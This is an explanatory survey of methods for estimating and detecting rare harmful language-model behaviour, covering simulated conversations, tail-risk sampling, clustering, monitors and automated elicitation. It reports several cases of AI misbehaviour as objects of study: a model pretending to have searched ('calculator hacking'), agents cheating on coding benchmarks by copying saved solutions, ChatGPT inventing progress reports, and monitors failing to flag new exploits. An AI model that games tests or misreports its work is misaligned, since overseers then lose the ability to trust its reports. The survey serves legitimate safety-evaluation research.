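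Simulated conversations have an advantage over ordinary safety tests because they give the model little reason to suspect it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

### How good the forecasts were

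Williams and colleagues first tested how well the simulation predicts whether a behaviour will become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the disallowed-content categories that both methods cover and where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts in 54%.

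The gap is less impressive than the percentages suggest. They represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism, where those prompts produced no violations from any model and so couldn't predict a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. If small changes are included, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the challenging prompts 16 times.

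Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 20 categories and three releases. But some behaviours are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The main statistical test also showed no overall gain from using the simulation to forecast GPT-5.4's rates instead of assuming that the old rates would hold. The simulation's forecasts were better in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

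Williams and colleagues note that the simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because selecting those categories guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor. A developer can't select them before release. The simulation is still useful for spotting possible large changes, which a no-change forecast can never do.

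The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not all made before the release. The researchers registered a first set in March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before they looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had miscopied one of GPT-5.2's rates, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. They corrected the error and reported all three versions of the result, none of which showed a significant gain over assuming unchanged rates.

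### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on real conversations between people and GPT-5.4. Since the conversations now matched, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from the environment. Without that problem, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this.

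Tools remain difficult to simulate, because an agent's next action depends on files and websites that may have changed. The team had a language model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Without those aids, the rate was 11.6%.

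Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies found it, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. But this is one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

All of these results depend on the graders. The same graders label simulated and real replies, so the same kind of false alarm can appear in both and make a forecast look accurate when both rates are wrong. The low rates limit how common false alarms can be. The grader flagged only 2.2 in 100,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for awareness of being tested, so its false-alarm rate for that category must have been about 0.002% or less. Low rates don't limit missed cases in the same way, and some categories can be recognised only if the model's written reasoning reveals what it intended.

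Outside researchers can run a weaker version of the simulation on WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

### The smallest rate that the search should notice

After the release, OpenAI searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. To work out what this rules out, Williams and colleagues assumed that the search finds every new behaviour that appears at least 10 times in the sample. They also assumed that there are at most 10 new behaviours, and accepted a 5% chance that any of those above the limit would appear fewer than 10 times. That allows a 0.5% chance for each one, so the detection limit is the smallest prevalence $\theta$ for which

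$$\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(N,\theta)<10\big]\le\frac{0.05}{10}.$$

A behaviour that appears 20 times on average in a sample of a given size has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, a behaviour needs a rate of at least 20/700,000, or about 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%), to be this likely to appear 10 or more times. A behaviour half as common would appear 10 or more times in only 54% of such samples.

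On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a behaviour with a rate just below the limit could happen about 280 times a day without contradicting OpenAI's result. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would take about 200 million conversations.

The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that the search finds every behaviour that appears more than 10 times. If the search detects only a fifth of the cases, and it takes 10 detected cases to reveal a pattern, a behaviour has to appear about 100 times on average, and the limit rises to 1 in 7,000. A search that relies on clustering might miss scattered cases altogether.

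The limit applies to behaviours that nobody has thought of. A grader designed to detect a specific behaviour can measure rarer ones, as it did for awareness of being tested. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Estimating such a rate requires either making the cases more common in the sample or assuming how the rate behaves beyond the data.

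### Oversampling the risky conversations

One approach is to label more of the conversations that look risky and then correct for having done so. Pinterest chooses items to label partly by a risk score from its existing safety models. If $q_i$ is the probability that a draw picks item $i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the item breaks the rules and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence from $m$ draws in a population of $M$ items is

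$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{mM}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{Y_i}{q_i}.$$

This version counts every item once, whereas Dobi and colleagues weight items by how many people saw them. Dividing by $q_i$ gives less weight to cases from heavily sampled groups. The estimate is right on average even if the risk score is poor, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

A sampling method can be right on average and still give a poor estimate from a single sample. Suppose 100 of a million conversations show a behaviour, and a classifier marks 10,000 conversations as risky, including 80 of the 100. Staff have time to label 2,000. A random sample of that size would contain 0.2 cases on average. If staff instead label 1,000 risky conversations and 1,000 others, they find about 8 cases among the risky ones. Each labelled risky conversation represents 10 risky ones, so the estimate is about 80 cases.

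The 20 cases that the classifier missed are spread over 990,000 conversations, so there is only a 2% chance that the other 1,000 labels include one. That case would count as 990 and raise the estimate to about 1,070. The average over many samples is 100, the correct count, but 98% of samples give an estimate near 80 because they include none of the missed cases. Oversampling therefore works well only if most of the rare cases have high risk scores.

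*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates failure rates near 1 in 100,000 by learning which inputs cause failures and concentrating its sampling on them. This suits the school mathematics problems in the study, where a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the failures. It would help much less if failures were spread thinly over many kinds of input.

### Extrapolating from the queries most likely to fail

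A model can refuse a dangerous request once and comply if the user sends it again. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour, such as compliance, on a single try. This probability is more informative than a single reply, because a query that never produced the behaviour in testing may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst queries will be in a larger deployment. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

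$$\log\frac1n=a\,Q(n)+b.$$

They fit the straight line, with slope $a$ and intercept $b$, to the ten highest scores in the test set. Solving for $Q(n)$ and converting back to a probability gives the forecast:

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p(n)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-Q(n)}\big).$$

The logarithm of the elicitation probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is at least $10^{-2}$ for one query in 10,000 and at least $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000.

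The formula comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in many kinds of random data follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They give an informal reason for this choice, but the main support for it is that the forecasts often work.

In the main experiments, the researchers had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured the probability that Claude models would answer each query with a particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest value of this probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries.

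The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, missing by 2.4 orders of magnitude. With 1,000 test queries, the average error fell to about 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. Forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been very far off. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence, and this happened with 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

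In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The probabilities in this test were much higher, which left less room for large errors.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten riskiest test queries follow the same pattern as the rarer queries in the tail. The second assumption fails if a rare failure has its own cause. For example, if one query in a million contains the trigger for a backdoor, a line fitted to a thousand ordinary queries won't predict it, however good the fit. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million.

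### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Jones and colleagues suggested that importance sampling could make elicitation probabilities cheaper to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, carry out this idea. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and give each harmful answer a weight that reflects how much less likely the real model is to write it:

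$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $k$ sampled answers, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The estimate is then half of 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

To make the unsafe version, the researchers take the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples and add it while the model writes. They then bring this version closer to the real model by blending the two models' word predictions, or by having the real model finish an answer that the unsafe version started.

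On 313 harmful requests, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

The experiments also show that a single answer reveals little about how often a model complies. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Some published estimates are as low as $5\times10^{-12}$. The study provides no way to check estimates this low, since 10,000 ordinary samples give little information about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000.

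Importance sampling relies on the unsafe version giving every important kind of harmful answer reasonably often. Suppose the real model can give harmful advice in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The unsafe version gives the first kind half the time, but the second kind only once in a million answers. With 500 samples, the second kind will almost certainly be missed, and the estimate will be about half the true risk. If one does appear, it gets a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high.

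Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event, and pushes it less strongly towards the event when a few samples start to carry most of the weight. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, it can start without examples of the event, but it needs a smooth score that measures how close the copy is to producing the event during training.

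The method was tested on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For simple events that depend on whether certain tokens appear, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. On GPT-2, using 128 samples per estimate for events below $10^{-7}$, 95% of estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is the strongest evidence that such rare outputs can be measured at all, but the models were small and the events were much easier to define than harmful advice.

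In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such altered models reproduce the real model's rare answers. They collected a billion answers from a small Qwen model and searched them for seven behaviours that a text search can identify, such as swearing or an unexpected Chinese character. No method was faithful to the real model while also using little compute. On one of the swearing tasks, adding a direction to the activations produced mostly gibberish, which the real model would almost never write. Samplers closer to the real model gave better probability estimates. Blending the samplers with the real model made all of them more faithful, which supports Angell and colleagues' use of blending.

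Angell and colleagues' formula is also limited to one request at a time. To estimate the prevalence in real traffic, a developer has to average the results over a sample of real requests, and the dangerous requests may themselves be rare. If one request in 10,000 has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer, those requests alone produce a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including even one of them, however precisely the developer measures the risk of each sampled request.

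### Reaching the tail in steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduce RARETRAP, which looks for rare prompts and needs only a model's replies. It divides one very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely steps. If $F_1, F_2,\dots,F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, then

$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}P(F_j\mid F_{j-1}).$$

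One experiment estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. It first sampled replies to 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth had at least 878 tokens. It then varied the prompts behind those replies, keeping only changes that still gave at least 878 tokens. Repeating this process with the longest tenth of each new set raised the cutoff to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118. In the final set, about a third of the replies (33.5%) reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore $0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000. The experiment used 3,700 replies in total, and ordinary sampling would have produced only about one reply of that length in the same number.

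This probability does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in real traffic, as Eshra and colleagues say. Their prompts are 40 tokens chosen by a random procedure based on another model's vocabulary, and few users write anything similar. Sonnet's safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts. The result can also depend heavily on which model the prompts are based on. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano had a 54.5% probability of giving a very long reply with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. The numbers are useful for comparing models on the same prompts. The researchers checked the accuracy of their estimates only in cases where ordinary sampling could also measure the probability, and the two methods agreed there.

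*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses similar steps to estimate how often a particular token is the model's most likely next token. It compares this with a quicker method that fits a simple distribution to the model's activations. The quicker method tends to overestimate how often the rarest events occur, because real activations contain more extreme values than the fitted distribution allows.

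Working in steps assumes that moderately severe behaviour leads towards extreme behaviour. This makes sense for length, since prompts that produce 8,000 tokens are a good place to look for prompts that produce 20,000. Many harms have no such scale. As Xun and colleagues point out, an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't. A developer could grade how suspicious each attempt looks, but the steps would then lead towards whatever the grader finds suspicious, and could miss an attack that begins with ordinary actions.

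## Rare harmful behaviour that cohort explanations miss

A cohort explanation may not show a harmful conversation even when the sample contains one. Suppose a developer runs Clio on a million conversations and sorts them into 2,000 clusters of 500. In five conversations, the assistant helps someone track down a former partner who has moved away to escape them. Those five conversations can be lost at several steps before an analyst sees the results.

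### Too few to form a cluster

If the five conversations had their own cluster, a minimum cluster size might remove it. Anthropic applies such limits to Clio's ordinary analyses but lifts them for safety investigations. The toolkit of Jiang and colleagues also has a cutoff. When it compares two models, it ignores any latent whose frequency differs by less than 3 percentage points. If one model gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 1,000 replies and the other never does, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, so the comparison leaves it out.

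Even without a minimum size, the five conversations probably wouldn't get their own cluster. K-means usually reduces its error more by dividing a crowded region than by giving a centre to a handful of unusual points. By the earlier calculation for poisoned training data, a group that makes up 1% of a cluster has to be about 8 standard deviations from the rest before splitting it off reduces the error more than cutting the cluster in half. A single conversation in a cluster of 500 would have to be about 18 standard deviations away.

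### Absorbed into a large cluster

The five therefore join a large cluster, perhaps "Find contact details and public records". Claude names the cluster after reading 50 random summaries from it. The chance that these include at least one of the five is

$$1-\binom{495}{50}\Big/\binom{500}{50}\approx 0.41.$$

The chance is also about 41% if the five are in five different clusters, because Claude reads a tenth of each one.

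So there is a 59% chance that Claude names the cluster without having read any of the harmful cases, and a 33% chance that it reads exactly one. One odd summary in 50 may not change the description, because Clio's instructions ask for a name that reflects most of the summaries and not just one or two. This is sensible, since a name based on one conversation would mislead the analyst about the other 499, but it means that Claude is following its instructions when it leaves the harmful case out.

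A model told to look for patterns can also overlook rare ones. Jiang and colleagues planted certain combinations in 1% of their texts, and the language model missed some of these combinations.

The five conversations might not stand out even to an analyst who opened the cluster. Clio's usual error rate is about 3%, so a cluster of 500 would already contain about 15 conversations that don't clearly belong, and five more would look like ordinary errors. Anthropic's reviewers judged 99% of cluster names accurate for random conversations and 96% for conversations that safety tools had flagged. The inaccurate names for flagged conversations usually described the harm too generically. The clusters in this second group contained only flagged conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate names are for mostly harmless clusters with a few harmful conversations.

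Anthropic acknowledges in *Clio* that the system isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Details lost before clustering

Clio's short summaries can leave out the detail that makes a conversation harmful. This is less of a problem for openly harmful requests, because when a summary omitted some of the requests in a long conversation, it usually kept the more harmful ones. Reviewers judged 98% of summaries of flagged conversations accurate, compared with 93% for randomly chosen conversations.

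The risk is greater when the harm depends on a detail that looks minor. A summary such as "Find the current address of an old friend" could accurately describe a user's request but leave out his earlier remark that she had blocked his number. Anthropic also warns that the summarising model can miss sarcasm, slang and recent news.

An accurate summary can also miss harmful behaviour if it describes the wrong part of the conversation. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of unexpected model behaviour, includes a case in which a user asks how to clean grout and the model Inkling adds an unsolicited sexual suggestion to its answer. A facet that records the user's request would put this conversation in a cluster about household cleaning. The summary, the cluster and its name could all be correct, but the analyst would learn nothing from them about the reply.

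In another case from the catalogue, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Clio might detect this because it already has a facet for the languages used in a conversation, though that facet was added for other reasons.

OpenAI has tried a method that looks for the model's mistakes first and clusters them afterwards. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes using language-model judges to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then identify what ChatGPT did wrong, if anything. The clusters describe the model's conduct and don't depend on a list of known failures. The method revealed, for example, that ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, which it couldn't do, and then invented progress reports.

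Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models. Examining only those conversations makes the search more efficient, but it could still miss most violations. If the mood worsens in a tenth of conversations, and violations are twice as common there as in the rest, only about 18% of violations would be in the conversations that the judges examine. A man who wanted his former partner's address and got it would show no frustration. In one of Sheahan's examples, a possible romance scam was found only because the messages that the user wanted to send expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

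### Concepts missing from the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder can detect a concept in a single text without clustering, which should help with rare cases. But its dictionary must contain a latent for the concept, and searching for that latent by description also requires a label. Jiang and colleagues had labels for only 61,521 of their 65,536 latents, possibly because Goodfire had removed many harmful ones. If so, the missing 6% probably include many that a safety team would want.

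Some rare concepts never get a latent, because training favours the latents that most reduce the average reconstruction error over the training text. Suppose a latent for a common phrase would reduce the error by 1 on one token in 10,000, while a latent for an unusual kind of threat would reduce it by 10 on one token in 10 million. The first reduces the average error 100 times as much, so a dictionary of limited size will tend to include it and leave out the second.

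In the bird photographs used in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), very few birds had purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept showed them. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that autoencoders recover a concept less reliably if it was absent or extremely rare in the training data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposed training specialised autoencoders to represent the rare concepts of a particular field. This could help with a known danger, such as biological weapons, but it requires choosing the field in advance.

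### Averages that hide a detected case

An analyst can colour Clio's clusters by the ratings of concern described earlier, in which a model scores each conversation from 1 to 5. If the model gives the five harmful conversations a 5 and the other 495 in their cluster a 1, the cluster's average is 1.04, barely different from a harmless cluster's. Anthropic's published chart of these averages omits clusters below 1.75 to make it easier to read. A cluster of 500 would need 94 conversations rated 5 to appear on the chart if the rest were rated 1.

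In this example, the model has already identified every harmful conversation, but the average hides them. Showing the number of 5s in each cluster would easily fix this. Averaging is harder to avoid when researchers look for a circuit, because a circuit averaged over a whole dataset can omit connections that only a few prompts use.

Users or models that deliberately make harmful conversations resemble ordinary ones make all of these problems worse.

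### Rare patterns and isolated events

More data can reveal a rare behaviour if it keeps happening in a similar way. At five cases per million, a sample of 100 million conversations would contain about 500, enough to fill a cluster of the original size. Smaller clusters can also reveal it. The table below shows what happens when Clio divides the original million conversations into smaller clusters, assuming the five similar cases stay together and an analyst needs 20 seconds per cluster description.

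| Conversations per cluster | Time to read all descriptions | Chance that Claude reads one of the five | Five similar cases, as a share of their cluster | One isolated case, as a share of its cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11 hours | 41% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 56 hours | 97% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 111 hours | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 556 hours | 100% | 50% | 10% |

With ten conversations per cluster, the five similar cases make up half of their cluster and could well determine its name, but an isolated case is still outnumbered nine to one. Giving each conversation its own cluster would reveal the isolated case, but the analyst would have to read a million summaries. Collecting more data doesn't help, because an isolated event has no similar cases to find.

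Finding a rare pattern takes less work if Clio clusters only the relevant conversations. Clio can first have Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether the user is trying to locate a particular person. If 10,000 conversations pass this filter and Clio sorts them into clusters of 50, five that show the pattern could make up a tenth of one cluster, and Claude would read all five. The analyst would read only 200 descriptions, which takes just over an hour. This works only if somebody already suspects the problem, because they have to write the question.

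### Reviewing what looks unusual

Another option is to have people read the conversations or actions that look most unusual. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, use a version of this idea to find misbehaviour by AI agents without specifying it in advance. Their tool summarises each action in two short lines, embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map. It then looks for regions where one group of actions, such as those of one model, is unusually dense:

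$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

Here $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions around point $p$, and $K$ is the number of groups. The tool ranks actions for review by favouring those that have a large difference and are far on the map from the actions already chosen.

Zhong and colleagues tested it on agents that cheated at programming tasks. In two of the three tests, agents could copy the solution from the project's saved history. One of these loopholes, in the Commit0 benchmark, was newly discovered. After the benchmark's maintainers closed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The third test used ImpossibleBench, whose tasks agents can pass only by cheating.

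The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, up to and including the first confirmed case of cheating.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Worst fit to the other groups' clusters (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Actions spread as widely as possible over the map | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope found the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than random review did. The two middle rows are more relevant to isolated events, because those methods favour actions unlike the others. Spreading the choices widely did worse than random review on average in all three tests. HDBSCAN did worse in one, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its best setting. Many unusual actions are harmless. Hodoscope succeeds because it looks for a concentration of similar actions that other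 groups lack.

The method therefore works well for rare patterns, at least at the rates in these tests. Cheating made up 1.1% of the actions on ImpossibleBench, and reading the project's history 2.0% on SWE-bench. The five harmful conversations in a million are more than 2,000 times rarer. Zhong and colleagues note that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster. The method also needs a group for comparison, and it loses much of its advantage if every group misbehaves equally often. The figures in the table count only actions from the group that was cheating, so a reviewer who didn't know which model to suspect would have to check some actions from each.

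Reviewing outliers has two further problems for isolated events. There may be too many outliers to review, as in Okcu and colleagues' study of an agent's reasoning, where HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned. A harmful conversation may also not be an outlier. The question about grout was ordinary, so only a map of the replies could have shown anything unusual.

### Checking every conversation

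A per-conversation monitor can flag a harmful case even if no other conversation resembles it. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attempts to track down a former partner and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations. In the sample of a million, it would flag about four of the five harmful cases and 500 others. A person spending three minutes on each could read them all in about 25 hours. Reading the 2,000 cluster descriptions would take only 11 hours, but would probably reveal none of the five.

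This works only if the monitor flags the behaviour as harmful. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's action of searching a project's history for the solution. The model rated the action as not suspicious, and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. A monitor that checks every conversation can still miss a new kind of misbehaviour every time.

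Showing monitors examples of newly discovered misbehaviour can improve detection in some and worsen it in others. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36.3% to 43.7%, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86.0% to 58.0%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger model, to focus too narrowly on those patterns. A developer who updates a monitor this way should check that it still detects the misbehaviour it detected before.

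Monitors of agents also need enough context. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) concluded that language-model monitors weren't reliable enough for high-stakes use, probably because it's hard to infer the purpose of a single low-level action. Summarising the actions hierarchically improved detection, especially with stronger models. The study's monitors included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, and current models are much more capable. But even a better model can't judge a single mouse click without context, as in the earlier click-farm example.

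A monitor that also rates severity helps reviewers find isolated cases. OpenAI's judges score each problem from 0 to 7, and Sheahan found that more capable judges agreed more closely with human experts about severity. Reviewers could read the highest-scoring conversations directly, regardless of which clusters they belong to.

### Searching for prompts that trigger the behaviour

Cluster analysis and monitoring of real traffic can find a behaviour only after a user has encountered it. Automated elicitation instead searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, often before the model is released.

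The largest public collection of results is WeirdChat, which Transluce released in July 2026. It contains over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and over 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models. The behaviours range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues used two search methods. One used a model's internals to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated and tested large numbers of prompts.

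A language-model judge then applied a checklist of yes-or-no questions to each reply. The search tended to exploit any gap in the checklist. For example, an early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. People therefore reviewed the results over several rounds, and a language model revised the checklist until the judge's verdicts consistently matched theirs.

Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour appeared. Some appeared in about 1% of replies and others almost every time. Resampling could also help a developer investigate a single incident from real traffic. If the model repeats the behaviour in 1% of 10,000 new replies to the same prompt, the developer has about 100 cases to study and evidence that the incident was not a one-off.

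These rates don't show how often a behaviour occurs in use, because that also depends on how often people write such prompts. For example, a service might have 10 million conversations a day, and its model might show a behaviour in 1% of replies to a certain kind of prompt. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a prompt, the behaviour occurs about 100 times a day. If only one in 100 million does, it occurs about once every three years.

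### Steering a model towards a rare reply

Some behaviours are too rare to find by sampling ordinary replies. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends an auditing tool called BLOOM. Given a short description of a behaviour, BLOOM has an auditing language model invent scenarios, play the user in a conversation with the model under test, and score the conversation. BLOOM-WILT also has the auditing model revise its approach based on which earlier conversations scored highest, and it steers the tested model's choice of each word.

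For the steering, the method runs the tested model twice, once normally and once with instructions to show the behaviour. It then samples the next token $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{normal}}(y)\;p_{\text{instructed}}(y)^{\beta}.$$

One behaviour they tested was a harmless tendency to bring up goblins. Suppose the model normally continues a sentence with "cats" 98% of the time and "goblins" 2%, while the instructed version chooses "cats" 20% of the time and "goblins" 80%. With $\beta=1$, the chance of "goblins" rises to about 7.5%, and with $\beta=2$ to about 25%. The method excludes tokens that the model would almost never choose normally, so the replies should still be ones it could plausibly write.

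Skapars and Manino tested four small models on eight behaviours, including racial bias, dangerous medical advice and resistance to being shut down. With the same amount of computing, their method scored higher than ordinary BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100%. These percentages are a judge's ratings of how strongly the behaviour appeared, not the share of conversations in which it appeared. The judge also helped choose which conversations to keep, which could inflate the scores, but the advantage was similar when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the conversations independently.

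On three behaviours, including dangerous medical advice, ordinary BLOOM scored Qwen3.5-4B more than 30 points lower than Llama 3.2 3B, so Qwen seemed much safer. With the extra search, both models appeared equally unsafe. A low score may therefore mean only that the search was too weak to find the harmful behaviour.

A behaviour can score highly in a strong search and still be rare. In one experiment, steering raised Qwen3.5-4B's scores for political bias and for encouragement of self-harm by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points. Matching the steered scores without steering required taking the best of 63 replies for political bias and the best of 898 for self-harm. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number of replies needed ranged from 11 to 898. These figures apply to scenarios that a language model invented, and real users may rarely create similar ones.

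Elicitation also can't find a behaviour that no person or model looks for. Skapars and Manino point out that a scenario goes untested if the auditing model can't come up with it. Elicitation also can't show what real users are planning. It could show that an assistant will help to locate a former partner, but a developer has to monitor real conversations to learn that somebody has asked it to. A developer can combine the two methods by training a monitor on elicited conversations and then searching stored traffic for similar ones.
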